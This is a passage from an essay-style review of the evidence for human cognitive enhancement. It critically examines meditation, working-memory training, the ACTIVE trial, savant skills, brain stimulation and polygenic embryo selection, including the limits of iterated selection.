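By contrast, in the trial reported in *Mindfulness Training Improves Cognition and Strengthens Intrinsic Connectivity*, 72 older adults improved on a combined cognitive score after eight weeks of mindfulness, while 74 who followed a cognitive fitness programme did not. However, these results compare each group only with its own earlier scores.

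### Three months in retreat

Perhaps an hour a day is too little. In the Shamatha Project, which began in 2007, 60 experienced meditators each spent three months at a retreat centre in Colorado. Researchers assigned half to go first and used the other half as a comparison group until their own retreat. The participants meditated alone for about six hours a day, mainly on their breathing, and met twice a day for group practice. *The Influence of Buddhist Meditation Traditions on the Autonomic System and Attention* reports that the first group had already meditated for an average of 2,668 hours.

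In one 32-minute test, lines flashed on a screen, and people had to press a button for every long line but not for the occasional short one. Most people get worse at this as they tire. After the retreat, the meditators were more accurate and their performance declined less during the test.

Seven years later, the participants had kept part of the improvement. Those who had meditated most since the retreat also showed less of the usual decline with age. But by then both groups had been on a retreat, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The participants had also chosen how much to practise. Anthony Zanesco, who led the follow-up, acknowledged in UC Davis' *7-Year Follow-Up Shows Lasting Cognitive Gains From Meditation* that lifestyle or personality might have contributed.

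Zanesco also noted that the benefits seemed to have levelled off after the retreats, even in the people who practised most. At six hours a day for three months, a retreat involved about 540 hours of meditation. Over the next seven years, the typical participant meditated for another 1,900 hours at home, and one reported almost 15,000. If better attention made meditation more effective, and this improved attention further, some of these people should have kept improving.

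It is also uncertain how far the retreat results apply to ordinary courses. *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial* compared a standard mindfulness course with a health course and found no difference in sustained attention, though the meditators may have become slightly better at telling apart the lines in the test.

### Working-memory training

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues made the boldest claim for mental training. They used a task called dual n-back, in which a person hears a series of letters while watching a square move around a screen. At each step, the person says whether the letter or the square's position matches the one n steps earlier, and n increases when they do well.

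Thirty-five people trained for about 25 minutes a day for 8 to 19 days. Their scores on tests of reasoning with abstract patterns then improved more than those of 35 untrained people, and those who trained for more days gained more. This was exciting because the tests looked nothing like the training.

The experiment had serious weaknesses. The comparison group did nothing between the tests. The psychologist David Moody pointed out that the people who trained for only eight days took a different reasoning test from those who trained longer, so the apparent benefit of longer training could have come from the difference between the tests. Those who trained longer also had only ten minutes for their test, far less than usual, which left little time for the hardest problems.

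In 2013, Redick and colleagues gave people 20 sessions of either dual n-back or a visual search task, while a third group did no training. Both trained groups got much better at the task they practised, but neither improved on any of the tests of reasoning, working memory or other abilities.

Expectation may explain some of the earlier gains. In 2016, Foroughi and colleagues used two flyers to recruit students for an hour of training, one advertising "brain training" and the other a study. The students who answered the first flyer improved on reasoning tests by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while the others did not. An hour of practice could hardly have made one group that much more intelligent, but those students may have tried harder on the second test because they hoped to improve.

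A 2017 meta-analysis by Soveri and colleagues combined 33 trials of n-back training and found that the gains shrank as the tests became less like the training. The effect size was 0.62 on new versions of the n-back task, 0.24 on other working-memory tasks and 0.16 on reasoning. A 2016 review by Melby-Lervåg and colleagues covered a broader set of working-memory programmes and found no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the comparison group also did some kind of training.

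Most of these trials were too small to rule out a slight benefit. Suppose training raises working memory by 0.24 standard deviations, and the correlation between working memory and reasoning is 0.5 and entirely causal. Reasoning would then improve by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points, and a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain. So working-memory training might improve general ability slightly, but almost certainly not by as much as the 2008 experiment seemed to show.

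### The ACTIVE trial

The largest trial of mental training in healthy older people, ACTIVE, began in 1998 with 2,802 Americans aged 65 or over. Three groups had up to ten sessions of training over five or six weeks, and a fourth had none. One group learned memory strategies and another learned to find patterns in series. The third trained for speed by spotting objects shown on a screen for shorter and shorter times.

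Immediately after training, 87 percent of the speed group, 74 percent of the reasoning group and 26 percent of the memory group had reliably improved at what they had practised. Ten years later, the speed and reasoning groups were still ahead on their own skills, despite so little training. But training one skill did little to improve the others. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training*, a summary of research on the ACTIVE participants, write that cognitive training "usually fails to demonstrate transfer" to other abilities or to everyday life.

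Speed training may be a partial exception. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* lists studies in which it reduced falls and almost halved at-fault car crashes. Noticing a car at the edge of one's vision is fairly similar to the training task, so the transfer is useful but not very distant.

The latest follow-up, *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026), looked for dementia diagnoses in the medical insurance records of 2,021 participants. None of the three kinds of training significantly reduced the risk overall. But among people in the speed group who had received extra sessions about one and three years after the first ones, 40 percent were eventually diagnosed, compared with 49 percent of the untrained group. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked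 to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) calls this a 25 percent reduction. That figure refers to the rate of new diagnoses over time, adjusted for differences such as age and health; the share of people ever diagnosed was 18 percent lower.

The comparison is not quite fair, because only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions could receive the extra ones, and they may have been healthier or better organised from the start. The best comparison is with equally diligent people whom the researchers had randomly assigned to get no extra sessions. The group with extra sessions had a 19 percent lower rate of diagnosis than this group, a result of borderline significance. But the diligent people without extra sessions did no better than the untrained group, so diligence alone doesn't explain the result.

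The finding also calls for caution because the preregistered plan did not mention the extra sessions, an omission that Coe and colleagues describe as an oversight, and because one of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the training. If the finding holds up, a few dozen hours of practice at most would be very little effort for delaying dementia. Even then, the training would preserve an ability, and the finding would be no evidence that the ability can rise above its normal level.

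### Why so little transfers

The problem is much older than computer training. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles and found that they improved much less at estimating other shapes and sizes. Thorndike concluded that practice carries over from one task to another only to the extent that the two share elements.

In the n-back task, a person might learn to rehearse the letters in groups of three and compare each new letter with the one in the same position in the previous group. This could greatly improve their score, but it wouldn't help them solve a puzzle about patterns. Similarly, the runner who learned to recall 79 digits did not get better at recalling letters.

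Practice can also improve how people use a capacity without enlarging it. In the attentional blink, for example, people often miss the second of two numbers that appear within half a second of each other in a rapid stream of letters, because they are still occupied with the first. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Jones, 2007) describes an experiment in which people missed the second number less often after intensive meditation training. But most people sometimes see the second number without training, so the brain was already able to do it. The meditators seem to have learned to give less attention to the first number.

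Using a capacity better could in principle help with everything, but it usually doesn't, perhaps partly because good use depends on knowing what matters in a particular task. Weigard and colleagues found that people with higher test scores were better at picking out the relevant evidence. Someone who practises n-back learns what is relevant in n-back, and has to start again when the task changes.

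### Longer training and calmer minds

Defenders of mental training can reply that a few weeks is very little. Children spend years at school, and schooling does raise test scores. *Does Dosage Drive Durability?* compared 10 and 20 hours of computer training in older people with mild cognitive problems, and only the 20-hour group still had its gains in everyday functioning six months later. The extra sessions in ACTIVE also suggest that the amount of training matters.

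Most evidence suggests that longer meditation training does not bring larger benefits. Whitfield and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of sessions and the size of the effect, 18 months of training did not help healthy older people, and the Shamatha participants stopped improving despite thousands of hours of practice. Apart from education, nobody has tested ten years of varied, demanding mental training that starts in youth.

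Tests of ability may miss the main benefit of meditation. *Impact of meditation‐only interventions on university students' resilience* reports moderate improvements in outcomes related to mental health. Someone who is less anxious may do better in an exam or a difficult conversation without being any more intelligent. In 2013, Mrazek and colleagues gave 48 students two weeks of classes in either mindfulness or nutrition. The mindfulness group's minds wandered less, and they did better on a reading test from the American graduate-school entrance exam. Much of the benefit came from the students who were most distractible at the start.

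The trial is small, but its result is plausible and fits Constantin's proposal to improve thinking by keeping emotions from interfering with it.

### Practising the skill of improving

A more ambitious proposal is for people to practise learning, noticing their own mistakes and choosing what to work on next, rather than training memory or attention. They could then apply these skills to improving them further. Supporters add that hardly anyone has seriously tried this for, say, 20 hours a week, so nobody knows where the limits are.

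The first round of mental training can work. In 2006, Roediger and Karpicke asked students to read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. A week later, those who had tested themselves recalled 56 percent of the passage, compared with 42 percent for those who had reread it. Students who make a habit of testing themselves can learn more in the same time in almost any subject. Training can also improve judgement. In the Good Judgment Project, less than an hour of instruction made volunteers' forecasts about 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers.

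There is very little evidence for further rounds of improvement. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit founded in 2012, has run workshops that teach people techniques for improving their own thinking. When it surveyed participants a year later, they reported being better off in several ways, but the survey relied mostly on their own ratings and had no control group. If the techniques compounded, some participants should by now be improving so fast that it would be obvious.

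A simple calculation suggests why these gains might not compound. Suppose someone loses 30 percent of their working time to distraction and poor methods, and each round of self-improvement removes half of the remaining loss. The useful share of their time rises from 70 percent to 85, then to 92.5, then to just over 96. The first round makes them 21 percent more productive, the second 9 percent and the third 4 percent. However many rounds they complete, their total gain cannot exceed 43 percent. Becoming better at self-improvement would let them finish the rounds sooner, but it would not raise this ceiling. To raise it, practice would have to increase what their brain can do in an hour without distractions or wasted effort, and the transfer trials have found little evidence of such gains.

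The ceiling would be higher if people kept discovering new methods as good as self-testing. But smaller gains are harder to recognise. Suppose a person's output varies by about 10 percent from day to day, and they test a new habit by using it on a random half of their days. They need about a month to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent gain. A 5 percent gain takes four months, and a 2 percent gain takes more than two years. Each time the gain halves, the test takes four times as long, so the rounds get longer as the gains shrink. Over two years, the person will probably change jobs, sleep differently or get bored of keeping records, and any of these could hide a difference of 2 percent.

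## Savant skills and exceptional memory

A few people have mental skills far beyond anything that training or brain stimulation has produced in trials. Some of them are savants, who combine an outstanding skill with a disability. Treffert and Rebedew (2015) distinguish congenital savants, whose skill appears early in life alongside a condition such as autism, from acquired savants, who develop a new skill after a head injury, a stroke, dementia or other brain damage. If damage can release such a skill, a gentler method might do the same for healthy people, as Constantin hopes.

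Congenital savants make up 90 percent of the 319 people in Treffert and Rebedew's registry, and three quarters of them have an autism-related condition. Their most common main skills are music, memory, art and mathematics. About 5 percent are mainly calendar calculators, who can name the day of the week for a date many years away. In a 1978 survey, parents of 5,400 autistic children reported savant skills in about 10 percent of the children. These figures come largely from reports by families and journalists, and the registry includes a few people whose main skill is supposedly extrasensory perception.

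### Kim Peek

Kim Peek (1951–2009), an American whose memory inspired the film *Rain Man*, had no corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. His cerebellum, which helps control movement, was malformed. Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant* reports that he had memorised 9,000 books and could read a page in eight to ten seconds. He knew every American area code and postcode, could give directions within any major American city, and recognised hundreds of pieces of classical music.

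Peek could not button his clothes, manage daily chores or explain many common proverbs. When his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he took this literally and slid down in his chair. His IQ was 87, but this average describes him poorly, because he scored in the superior range on some subtests and in the range of intellectual disability on others. Unusually for a savant, he understood much of what he had memorised. In his fifties he learned to play the piano with help from a music professor.

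Peek's reading speed is hard to believe. A page of 300 words has about 1,700 characters, or roughly 1,700 bits at one bit per character. Reading it in nine seconds means taking in about 190 bits a second, more than four times the fastest ordinary reading. Peek's knowledge was clearly vast, but the article describes no test of how much he could recall from a typical book, so the figure of 9,000 books does not measure what he knew.

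### Anne Adams

Anne Adams was a Canadian scientist who left her job in 1986, at 46, to look after her injured son. She took up painting, which became an intense preoccupation. In 1994 she finished *Unravelling Boléro*, which represents each bar of Ravel's music as an upright figure. Around 2000 she began to have trouble speaking. She had primary progressive aphasia, a dementia that damages the brain's language areas, and eventually she could hardly speak.

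In 2008, Seeley and colleagues published scans of her brain. Language areas at the front of the left side had shrunk badly. But some areas towards the back of the right side, which deal with visual and spatial information, had more grey matter and more blood flow than the same areas in healthy people of a similar age.

The disease may have weakened areas that had been holding the right side back. Alternatively, years of painting may have enlarged the areas she used for it, or those areas may always have been large. Nobody scanned her before she started painting, so the scans cannot show which explanation is correct.

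### Injuries that bring no gift

Case reports cover only people who have a gift, so they can't show how often brain damage produces one. The registry contains about 32 acquired savants, collected between 1984 and 2012. By one estimate, 69 million people a year suffer a traumatic brain injury, which would make nearly two billion injuries over those 28 years. Even if the registry included only one in every thousand acquired savants, the chance of an injury producing one would be about one in 60,000.

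New skills may be more likely to emerge in some kinds of dementia. In 2000, Miller and colleagues compared 12 patients with frontotemporal dementia who had artistic or musical ability with 46 who did not. But some of the 12 had only kept an ability from before their illness, and specialists may be more likely to hear about patients who paint.

Hardly any acquired savants were tested on their skill before the injury, so it is difficult to say how much they improved. *Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury* reports that a 40-year-old man developed new talents in painting, music, philosophy, public speaking, cooking and performing after a vehicle accident. He also had memory problems and difficulty with reading and walking. Tests from before the accident would be needed to tell whether he gained ability or only became more enthusiastic about these activities.

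Enthusiasm may explain a lot of savant skill. Tony Cicoria, a surgeon, suddenly craved piano music after lightning struck him in 1994. According to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, he then taught himself to play, practising before and after work. The lightning may have made him want to play, but he gained the skill through practice.

### Snyder's theory

In *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, Snyder (2009) argues that everyone has savant skills but most people can't reach them. The brain groups raw detail into concepts, which then suppress awareness of the detail. Someone looking at a chair is aware of a chair, but not of the exact angles and shadows that would let them draw it. In savants this suppression fails, which gives them what Snyder calls privileged access to the detail.

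The theory would explain why a skill can appear suddenly and why savants often can't say how they do it. It would also explain why the rest of us lack these skills, since concepts help people decide quickly from partial information. Savant skills would then involve the kind of trade-off that Algernon's law predicts.

Snyder suspects that savant skills are linked mainly to the left anterior temporal lobe, an area near the left temple that is important for the meanings of words and objects. Slow, repeated magnetic pulses can temporarily make a brain area less active. In *Savant-like skills exposed in normal people by suppressing the left fronto-temporal lobe* (2003), pulses to this area changed the drawing style of four of 11 students. Two of the four also got better at noticing repeated words in familiar proverbs.

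### Guessing the number of dots

Snyder's best-known experiment, from 2006, drew on a story about autistic twins who saw a box of matches fall and immediately called out "111", the correct number. Twelve healthy people saw between 50 and 150 items on a screen for 1.5 seconds, too briefly to count them. They guessed the number 20 times before 15 minutes of magnetic pulses, 20 times immediately afterwards and 20 times an hour later. They also did the test with sham stimulation.

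Ten of the 12 participants made more guesses within five of the right number immediately after the pulses, and eight of those ten got worse again an hour later. None of the eight improved and then worsened in this way with the sham. Snyder puts the probability of this happening by chance at about one in 1,000.

That figure is reasonable if he had chosen the pattern in advance. If each person is equally likely to do best in any of the three rounds, the chance of doing best in the middle round with real pulses but not with the sham is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. The probability that at least eight of 12 people do so is about one in 800. But 12 people is a small sample, and 20 guesses is a noisy measure of each person's accuracy. Someone with a 15 percent chance of success on each guess would average three successes but could easily get one or five by luck.

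The guesses also fit the theory poorly, because about 99 percent of them were multiples of five. If participants had perceived the exact number, as the twins seemed to, only about a fifth of their answers would have been multiples of five. The participants were therefore still estimating, though the pulses may have improved their estimates.

Snyder acknowledged in 2009 that the evidence was preliminary and needed independent replication. Young and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2004, when they tested 17 people on several savant-type skills and reported improvements in five of the participants. When each person takes several tests, some people will improve on at least one by chance.

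### The nine-dot problem

Snyder later applied direct current to both sides of the head to make the left anterior temporal lobe less excitable and the right one more so. Chi and Snyder (2011), in *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, tested 60 people on a puzzle that required them to abandon a method they had just learned. About 60 percent solved it with the real current, compared with 20 percent with sham stimulation. Reversing the direction of the current did not help.

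In 2012 the same pair tested people on a harder puzzle. Nine dots form a square grid, and the task is to join them all with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The lines have to extend beyond the square, which hardly anyone thinks of. Nobody solved it before stimulation or with sham stimulation, but 14 of 33 people solved it with ten minutes of real current.

The neuroscientist Chris Chambers criticised the experiment in *Brain stimulation to solve impossible problems?* (2012), a post on his blog NeuroChambers. Only 22 people took part in the comparison with sham stimulation, 11 in each group, and another 11 appeared in the results with no account of how they were tested. There was also no control task, so the current might simply have made people more alert.

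Chi and Snyder reported a p-value of 0.018 for the difference between the two groups, which matches five solvers out of 11 with real current and none out of 11 with the sham. Chambers objected that their statistical test looked for a difference in only one direction. Allowing for either direction doubles the p-value to 0.035, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05 but is weak support for such a surprising claim.

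Related experiments have had mixed results. Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues (2017) tested 66 people on verbal problems that require insight and found no significant benefit from the stimulation (*Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*). Salvi, Beeman and colleagues (2020) did find a benefit (*TDCS to the right anterior temporal lobe facilitates insight problem-solving*). Neither study directly repeated the nine-dot experiment.

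Even if the effect is real, suppressing the left anterior temporal lobe can also make people temporarily worse at understanding words and pictures. Suppression might help someone who is stuck because of a false assumption, but solving most problems also requires understanding what things mean.

### Practice and attention to detail

A rival explanation is that savants notice details, become obsessed with them, and practise for thousands of hours. Calendar calculation shows how this could work. A year of 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two when a leap day comes in between. There are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can start on any of seven days and may or may not be a leap year. A child who spends years looking at calendars could pick up these patterns without being able to state them. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic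 Ability to Learn Language* describes savants who do this after seeing only a few calendars.

*Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) compared autistic adults with and without savant skills. The savants reported more obsessional behaviour and greater sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations. They also took a different approach to learning to calculate calendar dates. These differences fit the practice explanation, although having a rare skill could also make someone more absorbed in it.

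The two explanations can both be partly right, since unusual access to detail would make practice more effective. But if Snyder is right, switching off the suppression should produce a skill within minutes, whereas if savant skills come mostly from practice, stimulation could at best make someone more willing or better prepared to start practising.

### People who remember almost every day

Some people can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. Researchers have identified nearly 100 people with this ability, called highly superior autobiographical memory, since describing the first modern case in 2006. The woman in that case, known as AJ, described her remembering as "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting".

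Exceptional memory for one's own life is a narrow ability. Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, reviewed 20 studies and found that most people with this ability have normal intelligence. They also do about as well as others on tests of language, creative thinking and most other kinds of memory. In one study, they were much better than other people at recalling what they had told an experimenter about their own lives, but no better at recalling the experimenter's stories.

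People with exceptional autobiographical memory don't seem to take in more than others do. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016) found that these people recalled no more events than a comparison group after a week, but more after a month, a year and ten years. This may be partly because they go over the past repeatedly. As a group, they score about as high on obsessional symptoms as people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and those with stronger obsessional tendencies recalled details more consistently. But not all of them report deliberately rehearsing their memories.

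Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013), in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, tested whether 20 people with highly superior autobiographical memory were immune to false memories. In one task, participants studied lists of related words and later tried to recognise them among other words, including closely related ones that had not been on the lists. In another, they saw photographs of a crime and then read an account containing six false details. They also answered questions about footage of a plane crash on 11 September 2001, although no such footage exists.

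| Result | Superior memory | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly recognised words from the lists | 77% | 65% |
| Wrongly recognised the related words | 70% | 71% |
| False details accepted, out of six | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Reported seeing the nonexistent film | 20% | 29% |

The superior group recognised more of the real words but were just as likely to falsely recognise related ones. They also accepted significantly more of the false details, though the groups did not differ when asked whether they remembered seeing those details in the photographs. People in the superior group therefore reconstruct the past as everyone else does, though they remember far more of it.

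### Memory athletes

Competitors in memory championships can memorize a shuffled deck of cards in under 20 seconds or 500 digits in five minutes. Many use the method of loci, which *Delaying memory decline* traces to the ancient Greeks and Romans. A person imagines walking through a familiar place and leaving a vivid picture of each item along the way. To recall the items in order, they imagine the walk again. For numbers, many competitors first learn a picture for each pair of digits. In *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2015) studied a man who had used such pictures to recite 67,890 digits of pi.

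Ordinary people can learn these techniques. In 2017, Dresler and colleagues gave people with no previous memory training 40 half-hour sessions on the method of loci. They recalled about 26 of 72 words before the training and 62 after it, and still did well four months later. People who practised working-memory tasks instead improved much less. Patterns of brain connectivity in the method-of-loci group also became more like those of memory athletes after the training.

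In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children who spent 22 days learning a picture for each number improved their short-term memory, but the gain carried over only partly to other tasks. Memory champions are also subject to the usual limits on speed, and even they memorise cards at only about 18 bits a second. Peek's reported reading speed would be more than ten times that rate.

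### Whether an exceptional memory makes a better thinker

An outstanding skill can evidently exist without outstanding general ability. Savants are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the definition of a savant requires a disability. Treffert and Rebedew considered 367 people and excluded 44 for having no disability. A brilliant mathematician without a disability would not count as a savant, even if she could multiply enormous numbers in her head.

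People with superior autobiographical memory are a fairer test because researchers select them for remembering dates and events, not for their IQ. Most of them are not unusually intelligent, as they should be if that kind of memory greatly raised general ability.

Even a perfect memory for facts might lead to little further improvement. Suppose a pharmacologist who spends a tenth of her working time looking things up could suddenly remember every paper she had read. The time saved would make her at most 1.11 times as fast. She might also notice connections between papers she would otherwise have missed, but she would still have to judge which ones mattered and test them. In Chalmers's terms, one capacity would have grown enormously without improving the others she needs.

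This does not refute the argument that better components can improve thinking, because solving a 300-step problem depends on holding intermediate results reliably, which is different from remembering what happened on a particular day decades ago. Three of the five studies that tested digit span in people with superior autobiographical memory found average results, so their advantage often does not extend to working memory.

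A few savants may have high general ability, which would challenge the view that savant skills stay isolated. Scientific American's *Islands of Genius* (2003) gives a usual IQ range of 40 to 70 for savants but mentions scores of 114 or higher. Daniel Tammet, an English savant known for feats of memory and language learning, has written several successful books. He has also competed in the World Memory Championships, so it is hard to tell how much of his memory comes from an unusual brain and how much from trained technique. *A case of co-occuring synesthesia, autism, prodigious talent* describes another man with an exceptional talent for languages, for whom letters and sounds have colours that seem to help him learn.

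A savant with a high IQ might have been just as intelligent without the special skill. An acquired savant would provide much stronger evidence if their scores on a broad set of reasoning tests rose well above their pre-injury level and stayed there. Some countries give such tests to military conscripts, so the earlier scores may already exist.

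## Genetic selection, gene editing and brain implants

Training, drugs and electric currents act on a brain that has already developed. Genetic methods could change how a brain develops, and an implant could add parts that aren't neurons. These methods are therefore more likely to be extendible, or easy to keep improving. So far, the only one companies sell for enhancing intelligence is a test that helps parents choose among their embryos using genetic predictions of intelligence.

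### How embryo selection works

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, the laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) explains that genetic tests can reliably find an extra chromosome, or a single mutation that causes a disease such as sickle-cell anaemia. Intelligence is much harder to predict because thousands of genetic variants affect it, almost all of them only slightly.

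A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the genetic variants that an embryo carries. Researchers estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the average test result by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people.

Some of the estimates are misleading. If a variant happens to be common in prosperous families, children who carry it may do well because of their upbringing. Comparing siblings largely avoids this problem, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* stresses that this check is especially important for embryos, because parents are always choosing between siblings.

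The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain = i × r × s

Here i is how far above the average the highest score is likely to be, in standard deviations (1.54 for ten embryos). The accuracy, r, is the correlation among siblings between the score and genetic potential for intelligence. The spread, s, is the standard deviation of that potential among siblings, in IQ points.

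To estimate s, suppose genes account for half of the variation in IQ. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225, so the genetic part is 112.5. About half of that occurs between siblings, so the genetic variance among siblings is about 56.25, and s is its square root, about 7.5 points.

If r is 0.35, choosing among ten embryos gives a gain of 1.54 × 0.35 × 7.5, or about 4 IQ points. A perfect score, with an r of 1, would give the maximum of 11.5 points, and real scores achieve less. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) includes the 11.5-point figure in a table, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces.

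### The latest scores

The most accurate score published so far belongs to an embryo-testing company. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of 0.355 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. This number must be converted before it goes into the formula, because test results also depend on upbringing and luck, while r concerns only genetic potential. If genes account for half of the variation, dividing by √0.5 gives an r of 0.50 and a gain of 5.8 points from ten embryos.

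The reasoning test had only 13 questions, so it measured ability imprecisely. After correcting for this and adding a sample of American children, the company's researchers estimated an effect of about 0.45, which means an r of 0.63 and a gain of 7.3 points. They did not publish the formula for the score, so nobody else can check how accurate it is.

| Embryos | Gain if r = 0.35 | Gain if r = 0.50 | Gain if r = 0.63 | Gain if r = 1 |
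|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 12.2 | 15.3 | 24.3 |

Estimates of the gain were much lower in 2019. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a score that accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in IQ. They simulated embryos from the DNA of real adults and found an average gain of about 3 points from ten embryos, or 2.5 from five, a typical number for one round of IVF. They also calculated that a score accounting for four times as much variation would double the gain. The new score accounts for 16 percent, so their formula has held up well.

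The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that the gain can't rise much further. One large study of siblings estimated that common variants account for 14 percent of the variation in IQ, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points. The company's corrected figure is higher, but both could be right, because unreliable tests make genetic effects look smaller and the 6-point limit isn't corrected for this. Scores that include rare variants might also allow a gain above that limit.

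Gusev also describes an analysis in which variants associated with higher scores when parents carried them tended to be associated with lower scores when children carried them. He doubts that genes work in opposite directions in parents and children, and suspects that the studies contain errors nobody yet understands.

### What parents can expect

Parents often can't use the embryo with the highest score, because it may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the essayist Gwern modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. With the scores available in 2016, ten embryos would ideally give a gain of about 3 IQ points, but the losses reduced it to between 0.4 and 0.7. If losses took the same share today, a gain of 7 points would shrink to one or two. The reduction would probably be smaller for young women with no fertility problems.

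The result for any one child is also very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which parents of average IQ choose from ten embryos using a genetic score that accounts for 15 percent of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 percent range runs from 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four.

They also tested the method on height, which is easier to predict, in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was below the family average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*. That was still better than chance, because the families had almost ten children on average, and picking a child at random would have found the tallest in only about three families.

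Companies tend to emphasise their most impressive figures. Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits including intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest, choosing the highest gains about 7 points over an average embryo, which is consistent with the table. Even perfect prediction could not produce a gain of 14.3 points over the average under Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions.

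Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public (2026) that the evidence doesn't support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of polygenic scores for embryos, especially for traits like IQ. Martschenko and Trejo note in Live Science (2026) that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a score should be before clinics use it. Accuracy also depends on ancestry, because most of the DNA data come from people of European descent. The company's score kept about 66 percent of its effect in African Americans and 59 percent in East Asian Americans.

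Embryo selection can improve as genetic scores get better, but only up to a limit. Under these assumptions, the gain from selecting among ten embryos can't exceed 11.5 points, and a hundred times as many embryos would only about double that limit. A large improvement would require repeated rounds of selection, each starting from the results of the last.

### Repeating selection in a laboratory

Ordinary selection can repeat only once per human generation. If each round added 5.8 points and everyone had children with someone who had gained as much, raising the average from 100 to 145 on today's norms would take eight generations, or about 200 years. Iterated embryo selection would avoid most of the wait:

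1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and choose those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are as large as desired.

Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the new eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less, so eight rounds could take four years. Sparrow's *In vitro eugenics* (2013) describes how scientists could produce several human generations in the laboratory this way, without any of the intermediate generations being born.

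Laboratories can already read an embryo's DNA and grow stem cells from the embryo. The main obstacle, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is turning stem cells into eggs and sperm. In 2016, Hikabe and colleagues produced healthy mice from eggs they had made from skin cells. In 2025, researchers in Oregon made human eggs using the DNA of skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

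The gains would probably shrink with each round. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, and the mixing of DNA in each generation separates the variants in the score from the ones that affect the brain. Ten rounds of 5.8 points would add 58 points, but if each gain were 10 percent smaller than the one before, they would add 38. Starting with many donors would provide more variation and reduce inbreeding, but the parents who raised the child would be less closely related to it.

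Iterated selection is repeated improvement, but it isn't recursive, because the embryos selected in one round can't improve the method used in the next. Every round would rely on the same score, which researchers had worked out from data on ordinary adults. The children would have to grow up before anyone could check the predictions or the children could help improve the method. That takes at least 20 years, however short the laboratory rounds become.

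Selection could also feed back into research more slowly, by increasing the number of very able people. If everyone in a generation gained 6 points, the share with an IQ above 145 on today's norms would rise from about one in 740 to one in 215. More scientists of that ability might well speed up genetics. But almost every couple would have to use IVF and have ten embryos to choose from.

### The argument for enormous gains

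The physicist Stephen Hsu argues in Nautilus' *Super Intelligent Humans Are Coming* that genetic methods could eventually produce people with IQs above 1,000. To see where such a number comes from, suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and each person has an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. The average person has 5,000 better versions, and the standard deviation is only 50, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, that is about 1,060 IQ points above the average.

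Nobody has come close to having this combination, so the absence of such people is not evidence that it is impossible. Selective breeding has also taken animals far beyond their original range. Nautilus reports changes of up to 30 standard deviations in some domesticated populations, and broiler chickens are more than four times as large as they were in 1957.

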